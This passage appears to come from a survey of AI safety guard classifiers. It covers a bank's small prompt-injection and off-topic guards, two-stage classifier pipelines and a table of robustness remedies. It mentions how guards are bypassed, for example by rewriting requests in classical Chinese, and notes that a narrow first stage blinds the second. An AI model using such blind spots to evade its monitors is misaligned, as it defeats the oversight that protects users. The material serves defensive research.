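Some applications receive similar messages every day. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) trained small guards for two internal tools at the bank JPMorgan Chase. One tool searches financial reports and needed protection against prompt injection (messages that try to override the system's instructions). The other answers questions about a cash management product and needed to reject questions on other topics.

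The bank had plenty of harmless messages but few harmful ones, so the researchers generated more harmful messages. One language model wrote examples, a second tried to tell them from real messages and explained how it did so, and a third used those explanations to improve the first model's instructions. The researchers trained the guards on 1,000 messages for the first tool and 500 for the second, and tested them only on real messages that people had labelled.

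| Model | Prompt injection: macro-F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic: macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-1B, untuned | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The prompt injection result is convincing because a guard with 1 billion parameters clearly beat a much larger prompted model on 581 real messages. Macro-F1 makes the off-topic result look better than it is. Of the 200 messages, 154 were on topic, so passing every message would give 77% accuracy, slightly more than the tuned guard's 76%. In both tests, the untuned Gemma model's scores are exactly what it would get by passing everything. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompts, so better instructions might also have helped it.

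Lakara and colleagues did not test either guard on a different kind of traffic. They warn that their synthetic data may not capture new situations and suggest passing ambiguous cases to a larger model or a person. It is also hard to guarantee that traffic will stay the same when people are trying to get past a guard. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guard trained on about 200,000 records. Within three months of releasing it, its developers had identified six kinds of threat that got past it. Three were new disguises, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were harms it had not been trained to catch, such as helping people gamble. A narrow guard therefore suits a tool for a company's own staff better than a chatbot open to everyone.

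### Pairing a narrow classifier with a policy reader

A small classifier can examine everything and send only suspicious items to a slower model that reads the policy. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm, according to its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard. Its small classifiers are set to catch nearly all relevant content, which they send to Safety Reasoner, the slower model. In some product launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing.

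The average cost of such a pair is

cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of harmless items that the first stage sends on. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the second model and sends on 5% of items, the pair costs 5.1% as much as using the second model for everything. Cunningham and colleagues cut costs by more than a factor of ten this way without a significant loss on their test prompts. Some pairs even did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, because the two made different mistakes and the first screened out some of the second's false alarms.

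However, the second model never receives what the first one passes. If the first stage catches 95% of familiar harms and 40% of unfamiliar ones, the pair cannot catch more than 40% of the unfamiliar ones, however good the second model is. Pairing therefore saves money but doesn't fix a narrow first stage. Two additions could help, though neither has been tested in this role. The system could also send on anything that a detector like T3 flags as unusual, so that a harmless message in Swahili would get a second check instead of being blocked. It could also send on a small random sample of the items the first stage passes, so that the developer could see which harms that stage misses.

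### The remedies compared

The table covers these remedies and those from earlier sections. The gains are not directly comparable, because some are measured against the base model, some against ordinary fine-tuning and some against another guard. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Remedy | Shift tested | Effect on unfamiliar data | Effect on familiar data | False alarms or computing | Tested on guards? |
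|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the policy in training | Financial policy | F1 up 0.05 to 0.12 over plain tuning | None | Lower precision; twice the data | Yes |
| Matched pairs of policies | New image policies | F1 from 12.1% to 67.0%, against base model | – | Second round of training | Yes, image guards |
| Tuning a model to read policies | Several policies at once | Accuracy up 12 to 14 points over base model | – | Slow, because it reasons about each item | Yes |
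| Adding other harms to training | Held-out assistant failures | Recall up 11 to 21 points | – | More labelled data | Yes |
| Translating the training data | Eight more languages | F1 on prompts from 63.9% to 84.8%, English included | – | Translation and filtering | Yes |
| Local tuning | Taiwanese prompts | Recall from 56.4% to 94.0% | No loss seen on one general test | Fewer false alarms | Yes |
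| Training on reasons | Adversarial prompts | Accuracy up 11 to 13 points | Up 1 to 4 points | Fewer false alarms | Yes, small guards |
| Training on partial answers | Answers still being written | F1 up 15 to 26 points over tuning on complete answers | Down less than 0.5 points | – | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Other image policies | Usually less loss than supervised tuning | From 1.5 points better to 11.5 worse | – | Yes, image guards |
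| Separate frozen experts | Two unseen datasets | Far better than one single guard, level with another | About the same | A router and five experts | Yes |
| Adding a guard's changes to another model | Korean, Chinese, Japanese | F1 up 4 to 12 points over original guard | – | False alarms from 0.9% to 4.6% on one test | Yes |
| One retrained layer | New disguises for one harm | Slightly below full tuning | Worse | About 4% of the chatbot's computing | Yes |
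| Linear probe with running average | New disguises for one harm | Similar to a small separate guard | – | About 0.1% of the chatbot's computing | Yes |
| Detectors added to a guard | Held-out assistant failures | Recall from 31.3% to 39.2% | None | 97.8% false alarms on safe Swahili | Yes |
| Detector trained only on safe text | Harmful text from other datasets | From far better than guards to worse | – | 2% to 88% false alarms at 95% recall | As a replacement for a guard |
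| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | New disguises for one harm | No significant loss | – | Cost cut more than tenfold | Yes |
| Narrow guard for one application | None | Not tested | Macro-F1 up 0.2 over GPT-5.2 | Very cheap | Yes |
| Checklist of questions | Other hate-speech datasets | Keeps more of its score, but not always ahead | Usually worse | – | Hate speech only |
| Averaging old and new weights | Six image shifts | Up 1.7 to 23.2 points over plain tuning | Down at most 0.3 points | None | No |
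| Probing before fine-tuning | Images; product reviews | Up 9.6 points on images, about 1 at most on reviews | Up less than 1 point | Extra training step | No |
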